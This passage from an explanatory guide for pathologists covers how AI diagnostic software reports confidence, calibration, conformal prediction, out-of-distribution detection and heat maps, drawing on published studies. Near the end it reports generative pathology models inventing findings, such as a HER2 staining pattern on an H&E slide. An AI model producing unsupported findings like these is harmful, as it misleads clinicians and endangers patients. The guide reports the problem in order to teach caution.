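| Unexplained miss, as with some of IGUANA's inflamed biopsies | The disease is visible, but nothing marks the slide as one the program will miss |

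## What a confidence score tells the pathologist

Many programs display a confidence score beside the result, usually as a percentage. A pathologist could easily take "93%" to mean that the diagnosis has a 93% chance of being right, and take a low score as a warning of an error that may not be apparent from the slide. Both readings are sometimes fair, depending on how the software computes the score and whether anyone has checked it on similar slides.

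### From raw scores to a percentage

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each diagnosis it can give. Raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so most programs convert them into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of a diagnosis = e^(its raw score) ÷ (sum of e^(raw score) over all the diagnoses)

The probabilities always add up to 100%. Suppose a program sorts biopsies of the larynx into four classes: non-dysplastic, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia (both precancerous) and invasive carcinoma. Here are two invented slides:

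| | Non-dysplastic | Low-grade dysplasia | High-grade dysplasia | Carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide A, raw score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Slide A, probability | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 92.7% |
| Slide B, raw score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Slide B, probability | 3.4% | 5.5% | 41.0% | 50.1% |

The program reports carcinoma for both slides. If it displays the highest probability as its confidence, the pathologist sees 93% for slide A and 50% for slide B.

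Other programs use the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 88 points for slide A and 9 points for slide B. *Simple and Efficient Confidence Score for Grading Whole Slide Images* (Lubrano, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, 2023) presents such a score for precancerous lesions, where the most likely mistake is to confuse one grade with the next. A program can also measure how widely the probability is spread over all the classes (its entropy). *When Foundation Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a larger method, and its formula would give slide A a confidence score of 76% and slide B 29%.

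The same raw scores could give slide B a confidence of 50%, 9% or 29%, depending on the formula. A pathologist who doesn't know the formula can't interpret the number. A gap of 50 points means that one diagnosis is well ahead, but if the highest probability is 50%, two diagnoses may be nearly tied.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the results that it gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test results into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct results, and average the differences:

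ECE = sum over bins of (results in the bin ÷ all results) × |share correct − average confidence|

Take 100 test slides in three bins:

| Slides | Average confidence | Correct | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 47 (94%) | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 80% | 24 (80%) | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 70% | 10 (50%) | 0.20 | 0.040 |

In the lowest bin, where a pathologist most needs a reliable number, the program displays 70% confidence but is wrong half the time, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) across all bins is only 0.045.

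A classifier's confidence scores can be well calibrated overall but much less so on images that divide pathologists. In *SCALE*, Liu and Hassanpour (2026) tested classifiers built on eight models, using images of colorectal polyps that had each been labelled by seven pathologists. The task was to tell hyperplastic polyps from sessile serrated adenomas, a distinction on which pathologists often disagree. With the foundation model UNI, the expected calibration error was 0.022 over all the images, but 0.150 on the 164 images where the pathologists split four to three. The other models showed the same pattern, with errors of 0.111 to 0.310 on the contested images and at most 0.035 on the images where at least six pathologists agreed.

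Part of that difference comes from the small number of contested images. If the 164 images were spread evenly over the 15 bins the researchers used, each bin would hold about 11, and by a rough calculation even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09. The lowest of the eight figures is barely above that, but the highest is far above it, so the problem is probably real for at least some of the models.

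A classifier's probabilities can be too low as well as too high, though researchers usually worry about overconfidence. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes a classifier for stomach slides whose probabilities of malignancy were too low by an average of about 11 percentage points, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.053. The ECE didn't reveal this because it measured confidence in whichever class scored highest, not the probability of malignancy. If such a system reports a 40% probability of malignancy, the pathologist should suspect malignancy more strongly than 40% would warrant.

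Good calibration alone doesn't make a program useful. If 30% of a laboratory's biopsies contain cancer, a program that displayed "30% cancer" for every biopsy would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a pathologist tell which biopsies contain cancer. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a benchmark of eight models on small image tiles, includes a similar case. With very few training labels, the classifier built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, had the best calibration on a set of breast lesions (after the correction described below) but the worst AUROC. It put 92% of the test tiles into one class.

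The simplest correction is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all the raw scores by one number before applying softmax. Dividing slide A's scores by 2 would lower its confidence from 93% to 68% without changing the diagnosis. The developers choose the number that best fits a set of slides with known diagnoses. Koyun tried this on 288 combinations of model, dataset and amount of training data. It removed most of the calibration error in some, but failed to reduce it in 49. Before scaling, the classifiers were underconfident in 252 of the 288. Koyun attributes the calibration results partly to a technical setting of the classifiers, so they may not carry over to commercial products.

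Programs that answer questions in words can also give a probability for each answer. *PathoJev* (2026) describes one such model and reports its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, as 14 and 18 percentage points on two sets of questions about image regions. With errors that large, a pathologist should treat the percentages as no more than a rough ranking of which answers are more likely to be correct.

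### Confidence on an unfamiliar slide

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If all four of slide A's scores were 10 points lower, the program would still display 93% for carcinoma. The calculation also cannot give "none of these" as an answer, because the probabilities of the known diagnoses must add up to 100%.

Training makes this worse because it teaches a model the boundary between its diagnoses using only examples of those diagnoses. A slide of something else can fall far to one side of that boundary for reasons unrelated to the disease, and so get a high score.

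Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that a confidence score is a poor way to detect slides unlike those a classifier was trained on. They trained a classifier to separate the two most common types of lung cancer, then gave it other slides, including brain tumours, breast cancers and immunohistochemistry slides. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the real lung cancers. In all six comparisons they report in detail, more than three quarters of the other slides also passed. For glioblastoma, a brain tumour that looks nothing like lung cancer, 84% passed. Using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability hardly helped, so softmax is only part of the problem.

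When researchers scan the same slides on different machines, a model's AUROC often changes little but its probabilities shift, according to experiments cited in both *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* and *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026). After a change of scanner, a fixed threshold therefore catches a different share of the disease, and a score of 80% no longer means the same thing as before.

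A laboratory can try to reset the threshold with its own slides, but this may not be enough. Hernandez and colleagues used 100 local slides to recalibrate the breast classifiers that had flagged almost every benign slide at a second hospital, and still didn't recover the original performance. One reason may be that the classifiers' ranking of slides had also changed, and adjusting the threshold or temperature can't correct a wrong ranking. At that hospital, the classifiers tended to give usual ductal hyperplasia, which is benign, a higher probability of atypia than they gave atypical hyperplasia, though that comparison included only 19 slides.

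More training data from the original source may not help either. Koyun trained classifiers on one source and tested them on another. Extra training labels rarely harmed calibration when the classifiers still ranked the new tiles well (AUROC above about 0.85), but worsened it in 86% to 88% of the combinations where the AUROC was lower. In the most extreme case, where classifiers trained on colorectal polyps had to find tumour in lymph nodes, the expected calibration error (ECE) for four large foundation models rose from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49 as the training set grew.

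### How common the disease is

Suppose a program detects cancer with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 95%. One laboratory uses it on biopsies from a referral clinic, where 40% of slides contain cancer, and another uses it in a screening programme, where 5% do. Per 10,000 slides, the results would be:

| | 40% with cancer | 5% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 3,880 | 485 |
| Cancers missed | 120 | 15 |
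| Benign slides wrongly flagged | 300 | 475 |
| Benign slides cleared | 5,700 | 9,025 |
| Positive results that are right | 92.8% | 50.5% |
| Negative results that are right | 97.9% | 99.8% |

In the referral clinic, a pathologist who disagrees with a positive result should probably look again before rejecting it. In the screening programme, about half of the positive results are false alarms, even though the same software has the same error rate on each kind of tissue as it does in the clinic. Negative results are more reliable in screening only because there is less cancer to miss, since the program misses 3% of the cancers in both laboratories.

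Prevalence changes the meaning of a probability in the same way. Suppose the program is well calibrated at the referral clinic, where 40% of cases are cancer, and it displays an 80% probability of cancer for a slide. The odds of cancer were 2 to 3 before anyone looked at the slide and are now 4 to 1, so the appearance of the tissue has multiplied them by 6. In the screening programme, where 5% of cases are cancer, the odds start at 1 to 19. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. The program would still display 80% there unless someone had adjusted it.

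This arithmetic holds only if cancer looks the same in both groups of patients. Screening tends to find smaller and earlier tumours, so sensitivity may also be lower in screening. Developers also tend to include a higher proportion of diseased cases in their test sets than a laboratory sees in routine work, so predictive values from those sets will make positive results look more trustworthy than they are.

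### What pathologists did with a confidence score

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing a confidence score beside the AI's result affects pathologists. Their program sorts biopsies of the larynx into the four classes used in the example above, and the confidence score is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. They had trained the program on 1,949 slides from one Paris hospital. One of the two lead researchers is affiliated with Tribun Health, a digital pathology company.

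Eight pathologists from different French hospitals each read the same 115 biopsies once with the AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. In the assisted reading, they saw the predicted class, the score as a percentage, a label of "high" or "low" confidence, and a heatmap that they could turn on or off. They had attended a video tutorial and received a written guide. Two experts outside the panel set the reference standard by reading the slides independently and then meeting to settle their disagreements.

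| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for carcinoma | 0.827 | 0.888 |
| Accuracy for carcinoma | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Agreement between pairs of pathologists (kappa) | 0.616 | 0.736 |
| Kappa on high-confidence slides | 0.731 | 0.809 |
| Kappa on low-confidence slides | 0.522 | 0.533 |

The 39 carcinomas produced 312 readings in each round. The gain in sensitivity means that the pathologists missed the carcinoma in about 54 of these readings without the AI and 35 with it. Their sensitivity with the AI was also higher than that of the model alone, which was 0.846. The paper's abstract also includes a gain in accuracy for high-grade dysplasia, but that gain was statistically significant only compared with the model alone. The pathologists' own accuracy rose from 0.788 without the AI to 0.803 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

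The AI improved agreement between pathologists on high-confidence slides and made almost no difference on the others. Even without the AI, the pathologists agreed less on the low-confidence slides, so low scores corresponded to slides that are hard for people too. Some of the extra agreement may come from all eight pathologists seeing the same suggestion, an effect that would occur whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

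#### The carcinomas that the model missed

The model's sensitivity implies that it missed six of the 39 carcinomas. All six had a low confidence score. Four showed tangential cuts, one had crushed tissue, and in one the carcinoma lay beneath normal surface epithelium. Tangential cuts may therefore make the model more likely to miss a carcinoma, but it's hard to know without a count of such cuts on the slides that it classified correctly.

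The eight pathologists made 48 assisted readings of these six slides. The pathologist missed the carcinoma too in 19 of them and correctly overruled the model in the other 29.

In 5 of the 19 shared misses, the same pathologist had found the carcinoma when reading without the AI. These are the most likely cases of harm, but people also change their minds between two readings of a difficult slide, so the AI may not have caused all five. Two less experienced pathologists, one recently certified and one a generalist, accepted the model's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia. Two head and neck specialists made milder errors. One accepted the model's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia, and the other rejected its diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia but chose high-grade dysplasia instead of carcinoma. The researchers conclude that less experienced pathologists didn't take the low scores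 into account and that the screen should display low scores more prominently. These readings are consistent with the conclusion about experience, but a few readings by four people can't establish a difference between beginners and specialists.

The paper reports 35 missed carcinomas in the assisted readings, 19 of which the model also missed. In 15 others, the pathologists called the lesion high-grade dysplasia when the software had correctly reported carcinoma, 12 times with high confidence. This under-reliance accounts for almost as many missed carcinomas as the shared errors do. The paper leaves the one remaining miss unexplained.

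#### Errors with high confidence

The low scores would have been a good warning about the missed carcinomas, but the scores were less help when the model mistook dysplasia for carcinoma. The paper's text reports that the model classified three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence. (The reported specificity implies six such overcalls, so this count is also uncertain.) The pathologists were able to correct all three because they judged the tissue for themselves, as the score gave no reason to doubt two of the results.

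Overall, the pathologists disagreed with the model in 32% of the assisted readings, and in about 30% of those disagreements they corrected a mistake by the model.

### Software that can decline to answer

If pathologists overlook low scores, developers can use selective prediction, in which the program reports results only for cases above a confidence threshold and refers the rest to a person. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that the relationship between confidence and errors matters here, not accuracy. A program that is wrong on 10% of slides may be safer than one that is wrong on 3%, if nearly all of the first program's errors have low scores and the second's errors have scores as high as its correct results.

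#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of the diagnoses the software can't rule out at a chosen error rate. Developers set aside slides with known diagnoses, called the calibration set, and don't use them for training.

Suppose a new prostate biopsy has a cancer probability of 30%. The program checks how many of the cancers in the calibration set had a probability that low or lower. If only 2% did, the program rules out cancer at an accepted error rate of 5%, but keeps it as a possible diagnosis at 1%. It runs the same check for benign tissue. If both diagnoses remain, the result is inconclusive and a pathologist has to decide. If neither remains, the biopsy is probably unlike anything in the training set.

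*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) explains that the method mathematically guarantees that the list will omit the true diagnosis no more often than the chosen error rate, provided that new slides come from the same distribution as the calibration slides. This means the patients, laboratory and scanner must all be comparable.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tried this on prostate biopsies. Their calibration set had 837 biopsies, and they chose an error rate of 0.1% for detecting cancer:

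| | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | Referred to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 biopsies, same laboratory and scanners as in training | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 biopsies with rare or misleading tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The errors fell because the program stopped answering on the difficult biopsies, not because the model became better at recognising cancer. A pathologist would want this for the rare tissue, since it included benign lesions that mimic cancer, such as adenosis and atrophy, and the program referred every example of those two. But it gave a wrong answer on two of the six biopsies with Cowper's glands, normal structures that can look like tumour. The calibration set contained 366 cancers, too few to establish an error rate as low as one in 1,000, so the 0.1% is better understood as a very strict setting than as a precise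 guarantee.

Grading was harder. When the researchers accepted an error rate of 33%, the program gave a single correct grade for 49% of the cancers. When they accepted only 20%, this share fell to 37%, and the program listed several grades for 43% of the cancers. A list of two neighbouring grades may still be useful, because it shows the pathologist where the uncertainty is.

The guarantee failed when the slides came from a different scanner or laboratory. Olsson and colleagues could detect such changes by comparing the program's outputs on a batch of new slides with its outputs on the calibration set. They could detect a new scanner from 49 slides, and a new laboratory with a new scanner from 10 or 12. A laboratory could run this check before relying on the software. The check would show that something had changed, but not which patients had a wrong result.

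Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, tested whether the lists make sense to experts. Four experts each labelled 438 image tiles from cervical smears as negative, low-grade, high-grade or artefact. The researchers applied three kinds of conformal prediction to three models. With an accepted error rate of 5%, the lists contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of the tiles, close to the 95% target. But only about a third of the lists matched the set of labels the experts had given. Many included a label that no expert had chosen, so a pathologist shouldn't treat every item on a list as a serious possibility.

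The length of the lists was also an unreliable sign of foreign tissue. When the researchers gave the models images of bone marrow cells, the lists became longer with only one of the three models. Conformal prediction builds its lists from the model's own probabilities, so if the model gives a wrong answer a very high probability, the list will be short and wrong.

A low average error rate can also hide a high one in some groups of patients. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this by calibrating separately for benign and cancerous biopsies, but the average could still hide higher error rates in some age or ethnic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which covers AI-assisted decisions in general, warns that letting a model abstain when it is uncertain can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, because models tend to be less certain about groups with few training examples. In pathology,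 a pathologist still diagnoses the patients the model refers, so the loss may mostly be a slower diagnosis or one made without AI help.

#### Detecting slides that don't belong

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a slide resembles the training material at all, before anyone considers the diagnosis. Kahya and colleagues' detector uses a foundation model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. For each diagnosis the classifier can make, the detector combines the numbers for one example slide with those for the written name of the disease. It then measures how similar a new slide is to the closest of these combinations. If the similarity is below a threshold, the software gives no diagnosis.

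At a threshold that accepted 95% of the lung cancers, the detector also accepted 5% of the glioblastomas, compared with 84% for the confidence score. Breast cancers can look much more like lung adenocarcinoma than glioblastomas do, and the detector accepted 23% of those from one collection. It did worst with rare lung cancers, which matter most in practice because a laboratory will sometimes send one to a lung program but is unlikely to send a brain tumour. The AUROC for separating rare lung cancers from the two common types was 0.87, compared with over 0.97 for non-cancerous lung disease. An AUROC of 0.87 means that the detector ranks about one in eight pairs of a rare and a common cancer in the wrong order.

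This kind of detector also can't catch errors on familiar material. If the program confuses two diagnoses it was trained to separate, the detector won't flag the slide, because the slide resembles the training data.

#### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to run several models and treat disagreement as a warning. Shen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of five foundation models and combined their results into one confidence score. The score depends on whether the models agree on a slide's diagnosis and how consistent their outputs are across parts of the slide. On seven tasks, including subtyping kidney, brain and soft tissue tumours, it ranked correct results above errors better than the best single model or a simple average of all five did. It was less dependable as a literal probability, and on the kidney slides the simple average was better calibrated.

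Disagreement between models can't reveal errors they share, such as those on the atypical breast slides that all four classifiers tested by Hernandez and colleagues got wrong. When models agree on a diagnosis, the method that Shen and colleagues propose bases half of its confidence score on the highest probability any model gives that diagnosis, and half on how consistent all the models' outputs are across the slide. If the models agree on a wrong diagnosis and their outputs are consistent, the pathologist will see a high score on a wrong result.

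## Checking a result against the slide and the patient

A wrong result can come with a high confidence score, so the pathologist has to check results against the tissue, the patient's other slides and what the clinical team knows. In *The Most Important AI Skill?* (2026), the academic pathologist Ioulia Chatzistamou suggests four questions. Is the model analyzing the correct tissue? Does the result fit the clinical context? Could the case be unlike those the model was trained on? What rare or unexpected finding might the model miss?

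### The check in six steps

The steps below turn these questions into a routine. The first steps check for mistakes that would make the later ones pointless, and the first three usually take seconds. The order is sensible but has not been tested as a protocol.

1. Confirm the patient, the specimen and the tissue. The pathologist compares the identifiers on the image with the request form and makes sure the tissue matches the label. This catches a result attached to the wrong case, many swapped blocks and some stray fragments from other patients. It misses a container that somebody mislabelled in the operating theatre, if the tissue is of the expected type.
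2. Check that the task is within the tool's stated use, including the organ, the kind of specimen, the stain and the findings it can report. This catches a "normal" result from a program with no category for the lesion on the slide. It misses weaknesses within the stated use, such as rare subtypes.
3. Check that the scan is adequate. Folds, crush, obvious blur and missing tissue are visible at this step. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, researchers looked for a common factor in the cancers that a program had missed, and found only poor cutting, poor staining and mechanical damage, in some of the slides. The step misses blur too slight for the eye and the effects of an unfamiliar scanner.
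4. Find the feature behind the result by eye. The pathologist goes to the marked area and identifies the cells or architecture that would justify the diagnosis. This catches many false alarms. Most of those in the prostate study came from known mimics of cancer and from inflammation dense with histiocytes. It misses lesions that fool the pathologist too. A negative result has no marked area, so the equivalent check is a search of the whole slide, which is often the work the software was supposed to save.
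5. Compare the result with the patient's other slides, stains, imaging and history. This catches a result that is right about the tissue but wrong for the patient. It misses errors when there is little to compare, as with a single biopsy, or when the other evidence is wrong. It can also lead a pathologist to reject a true surprise. In two of the prostate study's cohorts, the program found tumour on slides where pathologists had at first missed it.
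6. Ask whether the size of the value is believable. A rough estimate by eye catches a gross error, such as a tumour percentage several times too high. It misses smaller errors, because visual estimates are themselves imprecise.

### A tumour percentage inflated by inflammation

Before a laboratory sequences a tumour's DNA, someone must estimate what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Two commercial tests require more than 20%, according to Kiyuna, Cosatto and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Cellularity Estimation Methods*. If the share is between 10% and 20%, the laboratory should first cut out the tumour-rich areas (microdissection). If the estimate is too high, DNA from normal cells may dilute a mutation until the test misses it. An estimate that is too low may lead to an unnecessary repeat biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular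 Analysis*.

Kiyuna and colleagues, some of whom work for the technology company NEC, built a program that counts the cells. To test it, three pathologists labelled every cell in 41 regions of lung cancer. Among the labelled cells that the program detected, it correctly classified 84% of the tumour cells but misclassified 16% of the non-tumour cells as tumour.

Suppose a biopsy has 1,000 cells, of which 150 are tumour cells and most of the others are lymphocytes. At those error rates, the program would classify them as follows:

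| | Called tumour | Called non-tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tumour cells | 127 | 23 |
| 850 other cells | 136 | 714 |
| All 1,000 cells | 263 | 737 |

When the true figure is 15%, the program would report 26%, which is above the 20% requirement. The same error rates would inflate any true value below about 50% and reduce any value above it. Near the 20% threshold, the program would therefore overestimate, which is more dangerous than underestimating.

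These are average rates, and a program may do better or worse in inflamed tissue. The error Kiyuna and colleagues noticed most was the opposite one, in which the program counted small tumour cells scattered among larger ones as non-tumour. But the program in *Prediction of tumor origin in cancers of unknown primary origin*, which analyses loose cells in fluid, did mistake lymphocytes, degenerated histiocytes and an acute inflammatory exudate for tumour.

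In this example, there could be nothing wrong with the identity, the stated use or the scan. The pathologist would find the error by turning on the overlay that colours each cell. More than half of the cells marked as tumour (136 of 263) are something else, so looking closely at 20 or 30 of them should be enough to reveal the error. Lymphocytes are recognisable by their small, round, dark nuclei and very little cytoplasm. The pathologist can then exclude the inflamed area or count a sample by hand, and ask for microdissection.

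A glance at the overall percentage would probably not have been enough. Thirteen pathologists who estimated the same 41 regions by eye were off by an average of 13.2 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for the program. In one region where the true value was 83%, their estimates ran from 20% to 80%. Visual estimates also tend to be too high, according to *Pre-analytical Best Practices for RNA Sequencing from Small Biopsies and Cytologic Specimens*, so if the program's figure is lower than the pathologist's, it may well be correct.

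*Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* supports the same caution. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), was 0.65 between the software and a central expert panel, 0.59 between local pathologists and the panel, and only 0.47 between the software and the local pathologists. A disagreement between the pathologist and the software therefore doesn't show which of them is wrong.

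A disagreement between the program and the pathologist is a good reason to look again, because in the study by Kiyuna and colleagues the two mostly made their large errors in different regions. *PD-L1 expression assessment in Angiosarcoma improves with artificial intelligence support* describes pathologists reviewing their score for PD-L1, the immunotherapy marker, whenever it differed from the software's by more than 10 points. They reviewed 33 of 189 scores and changed 27, often because they had counted staining inside the cell when only membrane staining should count. Some of the changes may have brought the score closer to the software's without making it more accurate.

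### A convincing metastasis from the wrong node

Chatzistamou asks the reader to imagine a program that reports metastatic carcinoma in a lymph node. The program gives the result a high probability, and the cells on the slide look like carcinoma, so the pathologist has no obvious reason to doubt it. After three days, the pathologist learns from the surgeon that the node came from the wrong anatomic station.

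The pathologist could not have found the mistake by examining the slide, because the node does contain carcinoma. The mistake is about where the cancer has spread, which can change the stage and the treatment. In lung cancer, for example, a metastasis in a node on the opposite side of the chest means a higher stage than one in a node beside the tumour.

Only the first and fifth steps could catch this error. The pathologist would compare the label with the request form, the surgeon's notes and the imaging, and might find that the scan showed no enlarged node at that station, or that the operation never reached it. If the same wrong station appears in every document, the pathologist can't discover the error without hearing from the surgeon. The scenario is invented, so it can't show how often this happens. A pathologist reading without AI could make the same mistake, though a confident AI result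 may make calling the surgeon seem less necessary.

### How software explains a result

Many viewers display an explanation beside the result, usually a heat map, highlighted cells or images of similar cases.

An attention heat map colours each tile by the weight it received when the network combined the tiles into one result. The colours are relative. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), for instance, rescaled the weights on every slide to run from 0 to 1, so even an entirely benign slide has a tile in the hottest colour. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) explains that tiles with low attention, shown in cool colours, can still contribute substantially to the prediction because of what the later layers of the network do with them.

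Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM work backwards from the result to calculate how strongly each internal feature affects the score, then colour the places where those features occur. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies, that such maps show association rather than cause. To test whether a region influenced the result, the software has to alter that region and run the model again, which can take thousands of runs per slide. Because a blanked-out square doesn't look like real tissue, Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it in with neighbouring tissue.

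Highlighted cells are easier to check because the result is calculated directly from them, and a pathologist can agree or disagree with each one. The program that Kiyuna and colleagues built produces one map for tumour cells and one for other cells, marks each peak as a cell, gives it the class with the higher value and counts the marks to get the percentage. Cells left unmarked also need checking. In *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026), the part of the program that detects individual cells found fewer tumour cells in crowded fields than the pathologist did.

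To choose example images, the software compares the numbers that represent the new slide with those of stored cases and displays the closest ones. If the closest cases have several different diagnoses, the new case is probably ambiguous for the model. But two slides can have similar numbers because they came from the same hospital, as de Jong and colleagues found with foundation models, so the closest cases do not always show similar diseases.

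#### Why a bright area can be wrong

A heat map shows which areas the model relied on, not whether it interpreted them correctly. The arithmetic of a class activation map, a common type, makes this clear. Many networks average each feature over the whole image and then add the averages up, each multiplied by a weight. The order of these two operations makes no difference:

score = sum over features of (weight × average of the feature) = average over positions of (sum of weight × feature at that position)

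The map displays the sum in the last bracket at each position, so its average is the score, apart from a constant. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the map as an exact rearrangement of the score, so it can't serve as independent evidence. If a network mistakes a granuloma for cancer, the map will be bright over the granuloma.

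For *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues asked pathologists to review wrong predictions of HER2 status from H&E images. In 46% of the errors, the map covered both tumour and background, in 39% it highlighted non-tumour tissue, and in the other 15% it marked the right place. A pathologist might hope to notice the first two patterns in practice, but these reviewers could see that the predictions were wrong because they had the HER2 stain.

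Heat maps are more clearly useful to developers, who can use them to find hidden biases in a dataset. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* demonstrates this for tumour detection. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) built a slide viewer that lets users go further and test an explanation by running the model on selected areas.

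### Whether explanations help catch wrong results

Chapagai and colleagues ran a large radiology test without human readers. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per network from that hospital and from hospitals in California and Vietnam. They measured the plausibility of each heat map by how strongly it was concentrated on the chest. If plausible maps accompany correct results, this measure should separate correct alerts from false ones.

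The maps mostly didn't help tell correct alerts from false ones. At the original hospital, their AUROC for this task was 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, both close to chance, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for the model's confidence scores. In Vietnam, the first network's maps were somewhat informative (0.62), but a rule fitted at the original hospital weighted them in the wrong direction and made error detection worse. Adding the maps to the confidence scores never improved the AUROC by more than about 0.01.

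The measure is crude because a radiologist needs to know whether the map marks the lesion, not just the chest. The maps often missed the lesion too. For findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point on the map fell inside the reference outline at most 58% of the time, compared with 89% for the radiologists.

Experiments with pathologists usually show a heat map and a prediction together, so they can't isolate the effect of the map. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), eight pathologists had a balanced accuracy of 0.885 alone and 0.951 with both the prediction and the heat map. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) separated the cases by whether the software was right. Its 11 pathologists distinguished two types of liver cancer, with class activation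 maps available for every prediction. Correct predictions multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, and wrong ones cut the odds to about a quarter, at every level of experience. The maps didn't prevent that harm, though they might have reduced it. The pathologists in the larynx study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues could also turn on a heat map, but in some readings they missed a carcinoma that the model had also missed.

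Some comparisons favour explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that people who used the AI with heat maps performed better than people who used it without them, on tasks that included chest X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do, and relevant explanations were one of the things that helped. Three of the 11 also showed signs of over-reliance or related biases, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

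*Fool Me Once?* (2024) offers a reason for these mixed results. In its experiment on clinical decision support, explanations helped when their accuracy matched that of the AI's answer. When the answer was wrong but the explanation was accurate, people were more likely to agree with the AI. In pathology, this could happen when a program correctly highlights crowded glands but wrongly concludes that they are malignant.

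A poor heat map can also lead people to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that eight readers had first called benign but the software identified correctly. Seven of the eight thought the heat map marked the wrong region, and seven kept their benign diagnosis. The researchers chose this case as an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

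An explanation that doctors like does not necessarily help them. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, pathologists who graded prostate cancer preferred one type of heat map, and the researchers concluded that explanations increase trust. In Wagner and Schlippe's (2026) survey of 33 physicians, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% wanted AI to explain its diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

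Telling people how the software fails may help more. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 members of the public a program that assessed skin lesions and showed a score, a reliability rating and a heat map. Of the introductions they tried, only the one showing that a small rotation or blur could change the answer reliably affected how well people's trust in individual results matched the program's performance. Pathologists may respond differently.

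On this evidence, a heat map helps the pathologist find the area to examine. If it highlights a fold or a pen mark, the pathologist should examine the tissue more closely, but shouldn't reject the result for that reason alone. The pathologist should still check the tissue when the map falls neatly on the tumour.

### Generated reports

A vision-language model turns the slide into numbers, then generates a report word by word from those numbers and the words it has already written. It learns from slides paired with old reports. Those reports often include facts from other stains or the patient's history, so the model can learn to write such statements even when it has only an H&E slide.

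*On the Importance of Text Preprocessing for Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) tested this with moles and melanomas. A model trained on full reports wrote an average of 3.0 statements per report that nobody could verify from the slide. A model trained on preprocessed reports wrote none, but it made about as many factual errors. Better training text therefore removed the unsupported statements without improving how the model read the tissue. (A pathologist who didn't know who had written each report also found 0.7 factual errors per report in those by human pathologists, which partly reflects disagreement between experts.)

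Invented findings can be very specific. In *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025), researchers asked a model about HER2 on an H&E slide, and it described a staining pattern although the slide had no HER2 stain. It also reported that the lymphocytes were mostly CD4-positive, which H&E can't show, and gave percentages and counts for features that weren't prominent.

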